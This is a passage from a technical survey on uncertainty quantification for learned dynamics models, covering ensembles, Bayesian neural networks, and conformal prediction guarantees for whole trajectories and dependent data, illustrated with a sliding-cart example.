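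### Rollouts from an ensemble

To predict several steps ahead, Chua and colleagues start many copies of the current state, called particles. At each step, a particle moves to a state drawn at random from one ensemble member's predicted distribution. One version of the method picks a member at random for each particle at every step, and the other keeps the same member for the whole rollout.

The choice makes no difference to a one-step prediction but can matter a lot for a long one. Suppose the five members above disagree by the same amount all along the track. After 50 steps, the random slip contributes a variance of 50. If particles switch members, the members' errors mostly cancel, and the disagreement adds only 50 × 0.02 = 1. The standard deviation of the final position is then about 7.1 cm. If particles keep their member, the errors accumulate, and the disagreement adds 50² × 0.02 = 50,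 which raises the standard deviation to 10 cm. Keeping the member reflects that the cart's true dynamics do not change during a rollout.

### What five members could guarantee

Let the true average advance at some position be one number, and the predictions of M members be M more. Suppose that all M + 1 numbers are exchangeable and that there are no ties. The truth is then equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. It lies outside the members' range only if it is the lowest or the highest, so the range contains it with probability

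1 − 2/(M + 1) = (M − 1)/(M + 1).

For five members this is 67%. A 95% guarantee would need 39 members. Over 50 steps, the union bound requires 99.9% at each step, which would need 1,999 members.

Even the 67% does not apply to a trained ensemble, because the truth and the members are not exchangeable. The members share a training procedure, an architecture, and all or most of their data, while the truth comes from the cart. Anything misleading in the data or the architecture biases all the members' predictions in the same direction. If the cart has only driven on dry track, all five networks may predict an advance of about 10 cm on the oily patch.

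Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both normally distributed. If the two parts have the same standard deviation, the range of five members' predictions contains the truth 67% of the time, as under exchangeability. If the shared part's standard deviation is three times the individual part's, coverage falls to about 29%. With 39 members, the same change lowers coverage from 95% to about 52%. Disagreement between members depends only on the individual parts, so an engineer cannot tell from the ensemble alone which case applies.

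### Infinitely wide networks

The mathematics becomes tractable if each layer of the network has infinitely many units. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this limit to compare ensembles with Bayesian inference. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of two gradients, those of the network's output at x and at x′ with respect to the weights. In the limit, it no longer depends on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. If training minimises squared error, the trained network is

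f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)),

where X and Y are the training inputs and outcomes and f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training. Each member is therefore its own starting function plus a correction that makes it fit the data. The members differ only because their starting functions differ.

The starting function is a draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel is not Θ. The distribution of the trained members is therefore not the posterior of any Gaussian process, so a standard deep ensemble has no exact Bayesian interpretation even in this limit. He et al. correct this by adding to each member a fixed random function that supplies the missing variance. Each trained member is then an exact draw from the posterior of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. They prove that, in the limit of infinitely many members, the predictive variance of this ensemble is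 at least as large as that of a standard one at every input.

This makes the five-member calculation valid if the true function is also a draw from that Gaussian process. Given the data, the truth and the members are then independent draws from the same posterior, so the range of the five members contains the truth with probability 67% at any chosen input. For one particular cart, the verifier would still need a kernel bound, which requires an upper limit on the function's norm in the space defined by Θ. Engineers know even less about that norm than about the usual ones.

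The result also leaves out much of what real networks do. With finite width, the kernel changes during training as the network learns useful features, which He et al. name as a limitation. The exact posterior requires a known noise variance, while deep ensembles usually learn it. In their test on flight delays from 2008, the modified ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones on flights soon after the training period and better on later flights. They say no general rule predicts when the extra caution will help, because real models are always misspecified.

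### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution p(w) over its weights. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior given the data D,

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w),

so weights that explain the data well gain probability. To predict the next state, the network averages the predictions of all possible weights according to the posterior. Nobody can compute this average exactly for networks of a useful size, so engineers approximate the posterior:

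- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often independent normal distributions for each weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each prediction and uses the spread of repeated predictions.
- The Laplace approximation trains the network normally and then places a normal distribution around the final weights, with a covariance based on the curvature of the loss.

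Approximate posteriors can be far from the true posterior. Suppose two weights have posterior variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The usual form of variational inference with independent normals gives each a variance of 0.19. If a prediction depends on the sum of the weights, the standard deviation computed for it is less than a third of the correct one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object to dropout on more basic grounds. They argue that a sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the training data, which a dropout rate fixed in advance does not.

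### Credible sets and coverage

A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the true function were drawn from the prior, and the computation and noise model were exact, the set would contain the true function 95% of the time on average over such draws, at any sample size. As with Gaussian processes, however, a verifier needs the set to contain one fixed true function for 95% of data sets.

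By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, credible probability and coverage agree as data accumulate for a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters. This agreement can fail for models with infinitely many parameters, as Dennis Cox showed in 1993 and David Freedman in 1999. High-dimensional credible sets also lose coverage easily, because small errors add up. Suppose a posterior describes 1,000 independent quantities, and the actual errors are 10% larger than its standard deviations imply. A 95% interval for any one quantity still has 92.5% coverage, but the 95% credible ball for all 1,000 contains the truth only about 0.5% of the time. Nearly all of the posterior's probability lies in a thin shell, and the slightly larger errors put the truth beyond it.

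For neural networks, Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, use a spike-and-slab prior, in which most weights are either exactly zero or drawn from a continuous distribution. They prove that, as the data grow, credible intervals reach the correct coverage for two summaries of the true function: its average over the observed inputs and its average square. The function must be smooth but doesn't have to be a network. Even a correct average slip over the whole track gives little information about slip at the position where the cart must stop. The result for the average square also requires a smoothness (roughly, the number of derivatives) between p/2 and p for a function of p inputs. A robot arm with six joint angles, six speeds and six commands has 18 inputs, so its dynamics would need at least nine derivatives, but they don't have even one if the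 arm bumps into a table.

Wang and Ročková left uncertainty about the whole function to future work. Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, address it with a simpler model. They train a network on half of the data, remove its last layer, and use the outputs of the layer before it as fixed basis functions. They use the other half to compute a posterior for the weights that combine these functions. They prove that a credible ball around the estimate reaches any desired coverage asymptotically if its radius is multiplied by a constant times log³ n. For n = 1,000, log³ n is about 330, and the theorem does not give a value for the constant.

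The 95% balls clearly need some enlargement. Franssen and Szabó ran simulations with two functions and four sample sizes from 1,000 to 50,000, repeating each combination 1,000 times. The original balls did not contain the true function in any of the 8,000 runs, and the average error was two to four times the average radius. Multiplying the radius by log n, a factor of 7 to 11, gave coverage between 93% and 100%. When the radius was multiplied by the square root of log n instead, coverage for one function fell to 0.3% at the largest sample size. These simulations used ordinary dense networks, which do not satisfy the theorem's conditions, so they cannot show that log n would be enough for other functions.

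The theorem assumes known smoothness and noise variance, inputs spread uniformly over the domain, and a training procedure that nearly finds the best network. It also requires the basis functions to be nearly orthogonal, because otherwise, as Franssen and Szabó explain, two networks with identical predictions can have very different credible sets. For example, adding a layer with a single unit just before the output can leave a network's predictions unchanged, but the method then has only one basis function and becomes severely overconfident. The ball limits the average squared error over all inputs, so a large error on a short stretch of track could still fit inside it.

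Other theorems show that a posterior concentrates around the truth as data accumulate. *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Bai, Song and Cheng, 2020) proves this for a variational approximation. Concentration does not imply coverage. For example, if the error shrinks like 1/√n and the radius of the credible set is always half the error, both go to zero but the set never contains the truth.

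### A certificate about the posterior

In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) take the posterior as given and compute a lower bound on the probability that a trajectory of the model reaches a goal region while avoiding unsafe states. Their method divides the state space into cells and, like robust value iteration, works backwards from the last step. For each cell, it looks for boxes of weights that move every state in the cell to a cell whose lower bound is already known. It then multiplies the posterior probability of those boxes by the known bounds to get a bound for the new cell. Wicker and colleagues applied the method to simulated control tasks, including a car with a 25-dimensional state.

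The bound is always valid for the model, but it loosens quickly with the horizon. The method covers only noise values up to a cut-off, which Wicker and colleagues set so that the noise in each state variable stays within it with probability 0.99. The bound therefore loses at least 1% per variable at each step. If the cart needs 50 steps to reach its goal, the certified probability cannot exceed 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, even if the model always succeeds. A higher cut-off would reduce this loss but would require checking a wider range of next states.

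The certificate also depends on whether the model's weights are drawn anew at each step or once for the whole rollout. Wicker and colleagues average over the posterior separately at each step, which amounts to drawing new weights every time. Suppose the posterior for the cart's average slip is normal with a standard deviation of 0.14 cm, and a wall stands 20 cm beyond the predicted stopping point. The probability of a collision within 50 steps is about 0.26% with new weights at each step and about 2.3% with a single draw. A certificate that is correct for new weights at each step can therefore understate, by a factor of about nine, the risk that the same posterior implies for a cart with fixed dynamics.

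The proof covers only the model, not the real system. Wicker and colleagues state that their bounds are "valid only for a specifically trained BNN", since a different approximation to the posterior gives a different model. To apply a certificate to the cart, the verifier would need a limit d on how far any event's one-step probability can differ between the model and the cart, in every state. The posterior does not provide this limit. Given d, the probability of success over H steps could differ by at most Hd, which is 50 percentage points for d = 1% and 50 steps.

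### Calibration as an assumption

Theories of learning to control a system often assume a calibrated model at the start. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, write the assumption as

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a),

where f is the true average next state, μ and σ are the model's mean and epistemic standard deviation, and β is a multiplier that may change as data arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality must hold for all states, actions and rounds of learning at once. It therefore defines a model set. From this assumption, Curi and colleagues derive a general bound on how much reward their algorithm loses while it learns.

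Gaussian processes satisfy the assumption if the true function has a bounded norm. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not generally calibrated, but say that recalibration can make them satisfy the inequality. This seems too optimistic, because recalibration on held-out data corrects frequencies averaged over those data, whereas the assumption covers every state, including those the agent has not visited.

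A large enough β could in principle make an ensemble's intervals contain the true value, but the intervals may then be too wide to be useful. Suppose the members' means have a standard deviation of 0.14 cm on dry track, but on the oily patch they agree to within 0.1 cm and are all wrong by 3 cm. Then β must be at least 30, which widens the interval for the average advance on dry track to ±4.2 cm per step. Over 50 steps, this adds up to more than 200 cm, and the verifier can no longer prove that the cart stops before a wall 100 cm beyond its predicted stopping point. The engineer would also have to know about the oil to choose β = 30.

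Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, make a similar assumption to prove safety over an unlimited horizon. Their certificate is a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and non-negative at the start. If h is non-negative in some state, it must also be non-negative in every next state that the model's uncertainty set allows. By induction, the system never becomes unsafe, provided that the set always contains the true next state. Luo and Ma say that obtaining a model with theoretically sound calibration, especially under distribution shift, is a "challenging open question".

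In practice, Luo and Ma use the ensemble members' mean predictions as the uncertainty set. A handful of points will almost never include the exact next state of a continuous system, so the induction does not apply to their experiments. Their method still had no safety violations in four runs of each of four simulated tasks with a pendulum or a cart and pole. The four methods they compared it with all had many. These tasks had only two to four state dimensions. In higher dimensions, they found it harder to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated even on the training distribution.

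## What conformal prediction proves about whole trajectories

The guarantees for ensembles and Bayesian networks depend on the details of training. Conformal prediction avoids this by treating the trained network as a fixed function, so an inaccurate network makes the sets wider but does not invalidate the guarantee.

### Coverage from ranks

A nonconformity score measures how poorly an outcome matches the model's prediction. For the cart's next position, it could be the distance between the true and predicted positions.

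Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, meaning that every order of the draws is equally likely, but exchangeable data can also be dependent. Suppose the track is damp on some days and dry on others, and an engineer makes 100 runs on one day. The runs are dependent because they share that day's weather, but they are still exchangeable.

Split conformal prediction works as follows:

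1. Train the model on one part of the data and keep n other data points for calibration.
2. Compute the score of each calibration point.
3. Let r be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let q be the r-th smallest score. If r is larger than n, let q be infinite.
4. For a new input, return all outcomes with a score of at most q.

With 99 calibration points and α = 5%, r is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 2.1 cm, the set contains every position within 2.1 cm of the prediction.

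The proof takes only a few lines, as *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) shows. Suppose that no two scores are equal. The new score and the n calibration scores are exchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at most q exactly when its rank is at most r, which has probability

r/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Without ties, coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), because r is rounded up by less than 1. Ties can only increase coverage.

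This rank argument applies here because the old and new errors come from the same source. It failed for ensembles because the members and the truth come from different sources.

The argument also requires the engineer to fix the model and the score before looking at the calibration data. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia, 2024) warns against trying several settings and keeping the one with the most appealing sets. The chosen setting would fit the calibration data better than new data, so the calibration scores and new scores would no longer be exchangeable.

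### The coverage of one calibration set

For independent, continuous scores, the coverage from a single calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r. The probability r/(n + 1) is the mean of this distribution. The result follows from replacing each score with the probability that a new score is smaller. These probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the r-th smallest of them.

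For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, r is 901 and coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibration sets of this size give coverage below 90%, but only about one in 50 gives less than 88%. An engineer who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can use the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st.

### Whole runs as data points

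The steps of a single run are not exchangeable. For example, the cart's 50th position is always far beyond its first. But complete runs are exchangeable if they all start and proceed in the same way, so a whole trajectory can serve as one data point. A thousand runs of 50 steps contain 50,000 transitions but count as only 1,000 data points.

For each calibration run, the engineer has the model predict all 50 positions from the start and records the error eₜ at each step t. This error is the sum of the cart's slips so far, and because independent slips partly cancel, its standard deviation is only √t cm. An interval with 99.9% coverage at step 50 is therefore ±23 cm. It ends at 523 cm, short of the wall, so the proof succeeds, whereas chained one-step intervals with the same coverage extended past it.

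The remaining problem is to cover all the steps together. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) apply split conformal prediction to each of the H steps with an error rate of α/H, then combine the steps with the union bound. They prove trajectory-wide coverage both for predictions of the whole run made at the start and for one-step predictions made at each step. Verification requires the first guarantee, while a controller that replans during the run can use the second.

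The sets are finite only if there are at least H/α − 1 calibration runs. For 95% coverage, that means 999 runs for 50 steps, as calculated earlier, and 9,999 for 500 steps. With exactly 999 runs for 50 steps, the radius at each step is the largest calibration error at that step. The sets are also larger than necessary because the union bound ignores the dependence between steps. The cart's errors at steps 49 and 50 are nearly equal, so a run that leaves one set usually leaves the other, but the bound counts both misses.

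### One score for each run

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the union bound by giving each run a single score,

R = max(w₁e₁, …, w_H e_H),

where the w's are positive weights. If q is the conformal threshold for R, then with probability at least 1 − α the error at every step t is at most q/wₜ. For 95% coverage, 19 runs are enough to get finite sets at any horizon.

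With equal weights, the radius is the same at every step, which is far too wide at the start of a rollout. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore use a separate calibration set to choose weights that add up to 1 and minimise the (1 − α) quantile of R. The exact problem is a mixed-integer program, but they prove that an easier program without integer variables has the same optimal value.

Minimising this quantile is equivalent to maximising the sum of the reciprocals of the radii, so it favours narrow sets at the early steps, where errors are already small. If the end of the run matters most for verification, the weights could be chosen differently. The guarantee holds for any weights chosen without the data used to compute q.

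Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, using 50 trajectories to choose the weights and 596 to compute the threshold. Over 100 repetitions, average trajectory-wide coverage was 95.6% for a target of 95%, compared with about 99.5% for the union bound. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 over 25 steps, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. The method's sets were smaller than the union bound's in both tests. The difference was greater for the pedestrians because large errors were more common in that test, which made the extreme quantiles that the union bound uses much larger.

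The two calibration sets are drawn from the same data, so enlarging one shrinks the other. In the F-16 test, which had 1,000 calibration trajectories, using 400 of them for the weights instead of 100 made the uncertainty sets slightly narrower, but it also raised the standard deviation of coverage between repetitions from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

### Copulas

*Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) accounts for the dependence between steps more directly. Let Fₜ(e) be the probability that the error eₜ at step t is at most e. The copula C(u₁, …, u_H) is the probability that F₁(e₁) ≤ u₁, …, F_H(e_H) ≤ u_H all hold. It therefore converts coverage levels for the individual steps into trajectory-wide coverage. The union bound corresponds to the lowest value any copula can have at those levels.

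Their method estimates each Fₜ from one calibration set and the copula from another. It then searches for one level per step, minimizing the sum of the levels while keeping the estimated copula at least 1 − α. For the cart, a level of about 99.5% at every step is enough for 95% coverage over 50 steps, whereas the union bound requires 99.9%.

In five tests with a target of 90%, the copula sets had average coverage between 90.0% and 91.3%. On recorded car trajectories over 30 steps, they had an average area of 127 and 90.2% coverage, while the union-bound sets had an area of 397 and 98.8% coverage. The copula sets were less reliable on daily COVID-19 cases, where coverage fell below 90% in one of three trials. That test had only 100 calibration series for a 50-day forecast, and the union bound would need at least 499 to give finite sets. The finite area that Sun and Yu report for the union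 bound therefore cannot come with a guarantee of 90% coverage.

Sun and Yu also present a proof that their method has at least the target coverage at any sample size, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose a trajectory has two steps with independent errors, the target coverage is 50%, and the second calibration set contains a single trajectory. The method then sets the thresholds at, or just above, that trajectory's two errors. A new trajectory stays within each threshold about 50% of the time, so it stays within both only about 25% of the time.

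The proof fails because it ranks trajectories as if they were single numbers. One trajectory can have a larger error than another at the first step and a smaller error at the second, so there is no unique ranking. With thousands of calibration trajectories and a few dozen steps, the shortfall in coverage is probably small, which would fit the measured coverage.

Requiring the same level at every step repairs the proof. Each trajectory's score is then its largest value of Fₜ(eₜ), which is a single number, so the usual rank argument applies. In Sun and Yu's tests, this restriction made little difference to the size of the sets, which were between 8% smaller and 16% larger than those of the full method.

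### Passing one-step errors forward

*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* calibrates on single transitions instead of whole trajectories. It uses an invariant measure, which is a distribution over states that the system preserves, so if the starting state has this distribution, every later state does too. The engineer draws independent calibration states from it, observes one transition from each, and computes a threshold q for the one-step prediction error. If a new run also starts from this distribution, its one-step error at any given step is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

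To extend this to a rollout, the method uses the model's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the model can magnify the distance between two states. The rollout's error at the next step has two parts. The model makes a new one-step error of at most q, and it also starts from a slightly wrong state, which contributes at most L times the current error. Adding these up over k steps gives a radius of

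q(L^k − 1)/(L − 1),

or kq if L = 1. By the union bound, the sets at all k steps hold together with probability at least 1 − kα.

The radius depends strongly on L, the model's Lipschitz constant. Over 50 steps, the factor multiplying q is about 10 for L = 0.9, 50 for L = 1, and 1,164 for L = 1.1. For 95% coverage over 50 steps, the one-step error rate has to be 0.1%, and the cart's q at that rate is 3.29 cm. The radius at step 50 would then be 1.65 metres with L = 1 and about 38 metres with L = 1.1. Engineers can train a network to have a small Lipschitz constant, but the model then cannot represent a system that magnifies small differences.

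The cart's run towards the wall has no invariant measure, because the cart never returns to an earlier position. The calculation with L = 1 still applies on dry track, where the slip has the same distribution everywhere. With enough data to make sampling error negligible, the methods compare as follows for 95% coverage of the cart's 50 steps:

| Method | Half-width at step 1 | Half-width at step 50 | Fewest data for finite sets |
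|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound over steps | 3.3 cm | 23 cm | 999 runs |
| Largest error, equal weights | 15 cm | 15 cm | 19 runs |
| Largest error, weights 1/√t | 2.8 cm | 20 cm | 19 runs, plus others to choose the weights |
| Copula, same level at every step | 2.8 cm | 20 cm | 19 runs, plus others to estimate each Fₜ |
| One-step errors, L = 1 | 3.3 cm | 165 cm | 999 single steps |

The wall is 100 cm beyond the cart's predicted stopping point, and every method except the last proves that the cart stops before reaching it. The last method fails because it adds up the largest permitted error at every step, as if the cart always slipped in the same direction.

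However, the paper's own experiment seems to favour it. The test system has a rotating part and receives occasional kicks. With a one-step error rate of 2.5%, one-step coverage was 97.5% when the calibration states were drawn independently from the invariant measure, and 95.4% when they came from a region without kicks. Consecutive states from one long trajectory gave 92.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points across repetitions.

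Over five steps, the propagated sets covered 89.1% of trajectories, just above the guaranteed 87.5%, with an average radius of 0.39. Sets calibrated on the largest error in each trajectory covered 97.5% with a radius of 3.01. Sets calibrated separately at each step, with a 2.5% error rate and no correction for the number of steps, covered 88.7% with a radius of 2.33.

The radius is small mostly because of the chosen error rate. The kicks have a size of 3 and occur on 2.2% of steps, so a one-step error rate of 2.5% is just high enough for the one-step sets to exclude them. The chance of a kick within five steps is 11%, which accounts for nearly all the misses. The two methods with larger radii had to include kicks to reach 97.5% coverage at the later steps. If the one-step error rate had been 2%, q would have risen from about 0.13 to about 3, and the propagated sets would have been by far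 the largest. A kick is several times larger than the average radius, so the missed trajectories were typically far outside the sets, which would also matter to a verifier.

### Coverage for every starting state

All these guarantees are marginal, so coverage can still be poor in particular states, as on the cart's oily patch. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee the stated coverage from every starting state using finite data and no assumptions about the distribution. Suppose the cart's starting positions are spread continuously over the first metre of track, and a new run starts at exactly 30 cm. A short enough stretch around that point almost certainly contains none of the calibration starts, so the data look the same whether the stretch is ordinary track or ice that could send the cart anywhere within a kilometre. A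 method that guarantees 95% coverage in both cases must therefore return a set roughly a kilometre long even on ordinary track. The same argument works for any distance, so the expected length of the set is infinite.

The proof does not apply to a starting state with positive probability, because enough data will include runs from it. This is why guarantees for every state are possible in finite-state models.

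In 2019, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, that coverage hold in every group of inputs above a certain probability, without a list of groups in advance. To get 95% coverage in every group with a probability of at least 10%, an engineer can run ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5%. Misses then have a total probability of at most 0.5%, so even if they all fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do much better than this.

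If the engineer can name the groups, calibrating each one separately guarantees coverage in every group. Suppose the standard deviation of slip is 1 cm on dry track and 3 cm on oil, and 10% of steps are on oil. A single 95% interval of about ±2.5 cm covers 99% of the dry steps but only 60% of the oily ones. Separate intervals of ±1.96 cm and ±5.88 cm cover 95% of each. However, each group needs enough data of its own. The union bound over 50 steps requires 999 runs per group, so if 10% of runs start on oil, the engineer needs about 10,000 runs in total. With a single score per run, each group requires only 19 runs, which brings the total down to about 190.

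Often nobody knows which groups matter. *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) uses the calibration data to learn how to divide the inputs into m groups, based on how large the model's errors are. It proves a bound on the average squared difference between the coverage at each input and the target coverage. With unlimited data, the bound shrinks like 1/√m, but with n calibration points it has a second term that grows with m, because more groups leave less data for each. Since the bound is on an average over inputs, coverage may still be poor at any particular input.

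Another approach gives more weight to calibration points close to the new input. It can achieve approximate coverage at a single point if the distribution of errors changes smoothly, an assumption that rules out the hidden sheet of ice. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) compares simulated coverage errors for this method with a rate of n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β measures smoothness and d is the number of input dimensions. At that rate, with β = 1, halving the error takes eight times as much data in one dimension and about a million times as much for a robot arm with 18 inputs.

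Zhou and colleagues instead adapt the sets to each trajectory as it unfolds. Their method widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it after a success, then enlarges all the intervals by a margin calibrated on whole trajectories. They prove only marginal coverage, but in their experiments the method covered the less predictable trajectories better than earlier methods did. In its basic form, the method also needs the observed value at each step before it can predict the next one, so it cannot provide a verifier with sets for the whole run in advance.

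### The runs that the guarantee covers

The new run must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the sets describe outcomes under the controller and starting distribution that produced the calibration data. If a new task always starts the cart in a region where only 10% of the calibration runs started, coverage could be as low as 50%. A 95% guarantee allows the sets to miss 5% of runs, and all of those runs might start in that region.

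A new controller may take the system to states that no calibration run visited. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* notes that a change in the feedback policy can alter the invariant measure and invalidate the calibration. The planning method of Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues has a similar limit. It predicts how pedestrians move around a robot and assumes that the robot's actions do not affect those movements. The researchers consider this approximately true for a self-driving car that drives cautiously.

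The model sets for finite-state systems apply to every controller, but building them requires data on every state and action. Conformal prediction can give 95% coverage from as few as 19 runs because the guarantee applies to only one controller. An engineer who wants to compare ten controllers and use the best one needs calibration runs for each. Dividing the allowed 5% error equally gives each controller 0.5%, which requires at least 199 runs per controller, or 1,990 in total. A planner that searches through thousands of action sequences cannot collect runs for every one, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to the sequence it picks.

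## What can be proved when data are dependent or shift

The conformal guarantees for whole trajectories require many calibration runs that are exchangeable with the new run. An engineer may instead have one long run, in which each step depends on earlier ones. Conditions may also change between calibration and use, or a planner may choose actions that are rare in the calibration data. Weaker guarantees are still possible in these cases, but most depend on a quantity the engineer has to know or assume.

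### A single long run

Suppose the cart drives 2,000 steps along a track with short damp patches, and the engineer calibrates on the one-step errors. A large slip makes another large slip more likely a few steps later, so the errors are not exchangeable. But errors from distant parts of the track are nearly independent.

Mixing coefficients describe how quickly this dependence fades. The coefficient β(τ) is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the past and the future, separated by τ steps, and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The coefficient is zero for independent data, and a process is β-mixing if β(τ) approaches zero as τ grows.

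Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, study ordinary split conformal prediction on a stationary process, meaning one whose probabilities do not change over time. They prove that after n steps, the set for the next outcome has coverage of at least

1 − α − min_τ {(τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ)},

where L is the model's memory, the number of earlier data points it uses besides the current input. For n = 2,000, L = 0, τ = 50 and β(50) = 0.001, the loss is at most 50/2,001 + 0.002, or about 2.7 percentage points. An engineer who wants at least 95% coverage can therefore calibrate at 97.7%.

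The proof compares the new score with each calibration score. Removing τ scores from the sequence leaves two nearly independent blocks, so swapping them changes their joint distribution by at most 2β(τ). The swap can move any chosen calibration score to the end of the sequence, where the new score was. The new score is therefore about as likely to be among the largest as a calibration score picked at random. Removing the τ scores changes a score's rank by at most τ, which accounts for the other term.

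Barber and Pananjady construct stationary processes whose loss of coverage matches this bound up to a constant factor. The loss is at least (1 − α)/4 times the bound, or about 0.6 points in the example. They also simulated errors that were each the sum of t + 1 consecutive random disturbances, with a million trials for each plotted value. The loss of coverage appeared proportional to t/n. The theorem gives the same rate, because errors more than t steps apart are independent in this process.

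The 2.7-point limit on the loss applies when the engineer trained the model on separate data. If the training data come from an earlier part of the same run, the first calibration scores may depend on the model. The theorem for this case includes a second gap, between training and calibration. If both gaps are 50 steps and the other numbers stay the same, the limit rises to about 3.1 points.

The possible loss depends on how quickly the influence of past states fades. For stable linear systems with normal noise, Lee and Matni show that the mixing coefficient β(τ) is at most a constant times ρ^τ, where the spectral radius ρ is the factor by which disturbances eventually shrink at each step. If the constant is 1, a coefficient of 0.001 after 50 steps corresponds to a ρ of about 0.87. With ρ = 0.99, the best choice of τ is about 370 steps, and the possible loss is 23 points. For an unknown system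 with a neural model, nobody can determine β(τ) from the data without further assumptions, so it plays much the same role as the unknown norm in the kernel theorems.

### Other results for dependent data

In an earlier theorem by Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), from *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, the loss grows like the square root of τ/n. For τ = 50 and n = 2,000, this is 16 percentage points before including constants and logarithms. However, their method limits the share of misses over a whole test period, with high probability, whereas Barber and Pananjady's theorem concerns the average for one new step. Oliveira and colleagues can also guarantee approximate coverage within groups of inputs that occur often enough.

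In *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, Zheng and Proutiere (2024) bound the error in coverage for Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, without assuming stationarity. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps until the chain's distribution is within 0.25 of its long-run distribution in total variation, from any starting state. They prove that the error is of order √(t_mix ln n / n). Keeping only every K-th calibration point, with K chosen well, reduces this to order t_mix/(n ln n).

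The improvement may not help much with only a few thousand steps. One of their test systems is a random walk on a ring of 20 positions, with ρ of about 0.98. By their formula, the best K for n = 2,000 is more than 200, which leaves fewer than ten calibration points, and a finite 95% set needs at least 19. In their simulations and in tests on exchange rates and electricity prices, coverage was close to the target with or without thinning, at least when there was plenty of data. Thinning therefore seems to improve the proof more than the sets. For a stationary chain that mixes exponentially fast, Barber and Pananjady's later theorem also gives a loss of order t_mix ln n / n without discarding any data.

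Lee and Matni prove a guarantee that holds with high probability over the single calibration trajectory, instead of on average over such trajectories. Their most general version does not require mixing, and it bounds how far the miss rate at the next step, given everything that has happened so far, can exceed the target. The bound is the sum of two terms. For 2,000 equally weighted steps and 95% confidence, the first is √(8 ln 20/2000), or about 11 percentage points. The second is the difference between the miss probability at the next step and the average over past steps. If the cart is about to leave dry track for a long sheet of ice, this difference could be close to 100 percentage points, and it would be impossible to tell from the calibration data.

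Mixing can also fail for very simple processes. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, give the example

Yₜ = (Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ)/2,

where εₜ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The influence of each coin toss halves at every step, but the exact value of Y records all the earlier tosses in its binary digits. With a constant prediction of 1/2, any later score determines all the earlier ones exactly, so the mixing coefficients never approach zero. Zhai and colleagues measure dependence differently, by how much one changed coin toss affects later scores. This effect does fade, and they prove that coverage approaches the target.

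The trade-off is a much looser bound. With the paper's own estimate of the dependence in this example, the theorem applies to 95% sets only from about 312,000 calibration points, and even then it allows an error of 7.5 percentage points. The paper also gives a faster-converging bound for scores with smooth conditional distributions, but a coin toss does not satisfy that condition.

Most of these theorems apply to one new outcome, but a verifier needs sets for a whole rollout. The engineer can treat each stretch of 51 consecutive states in the run as one data point and use the largest of its 50 prediction errors as the score. Neighbouring stretches share nearly all their states, so the gap between them must grow by the length of the horizon. In the earlier example, this raises τ from 50 to 100 and the limit on the loss from 2.7 to 5.2 points. The engineer must also allow for the last 49 stretches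 before the forecast, which are still incomplete when it begins. The guarantee is still marginal, so coverage can be considerably lower just after a large slip, when the cart is probably on a damp patch.

### Shifts with known weights

If an engineer knows how the new conditions differ from those of the calibration data, weighted conformal prediction can restore the full guarantee. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Aaditya Ramdas introduced it in 2019 for covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for each input stays the same.

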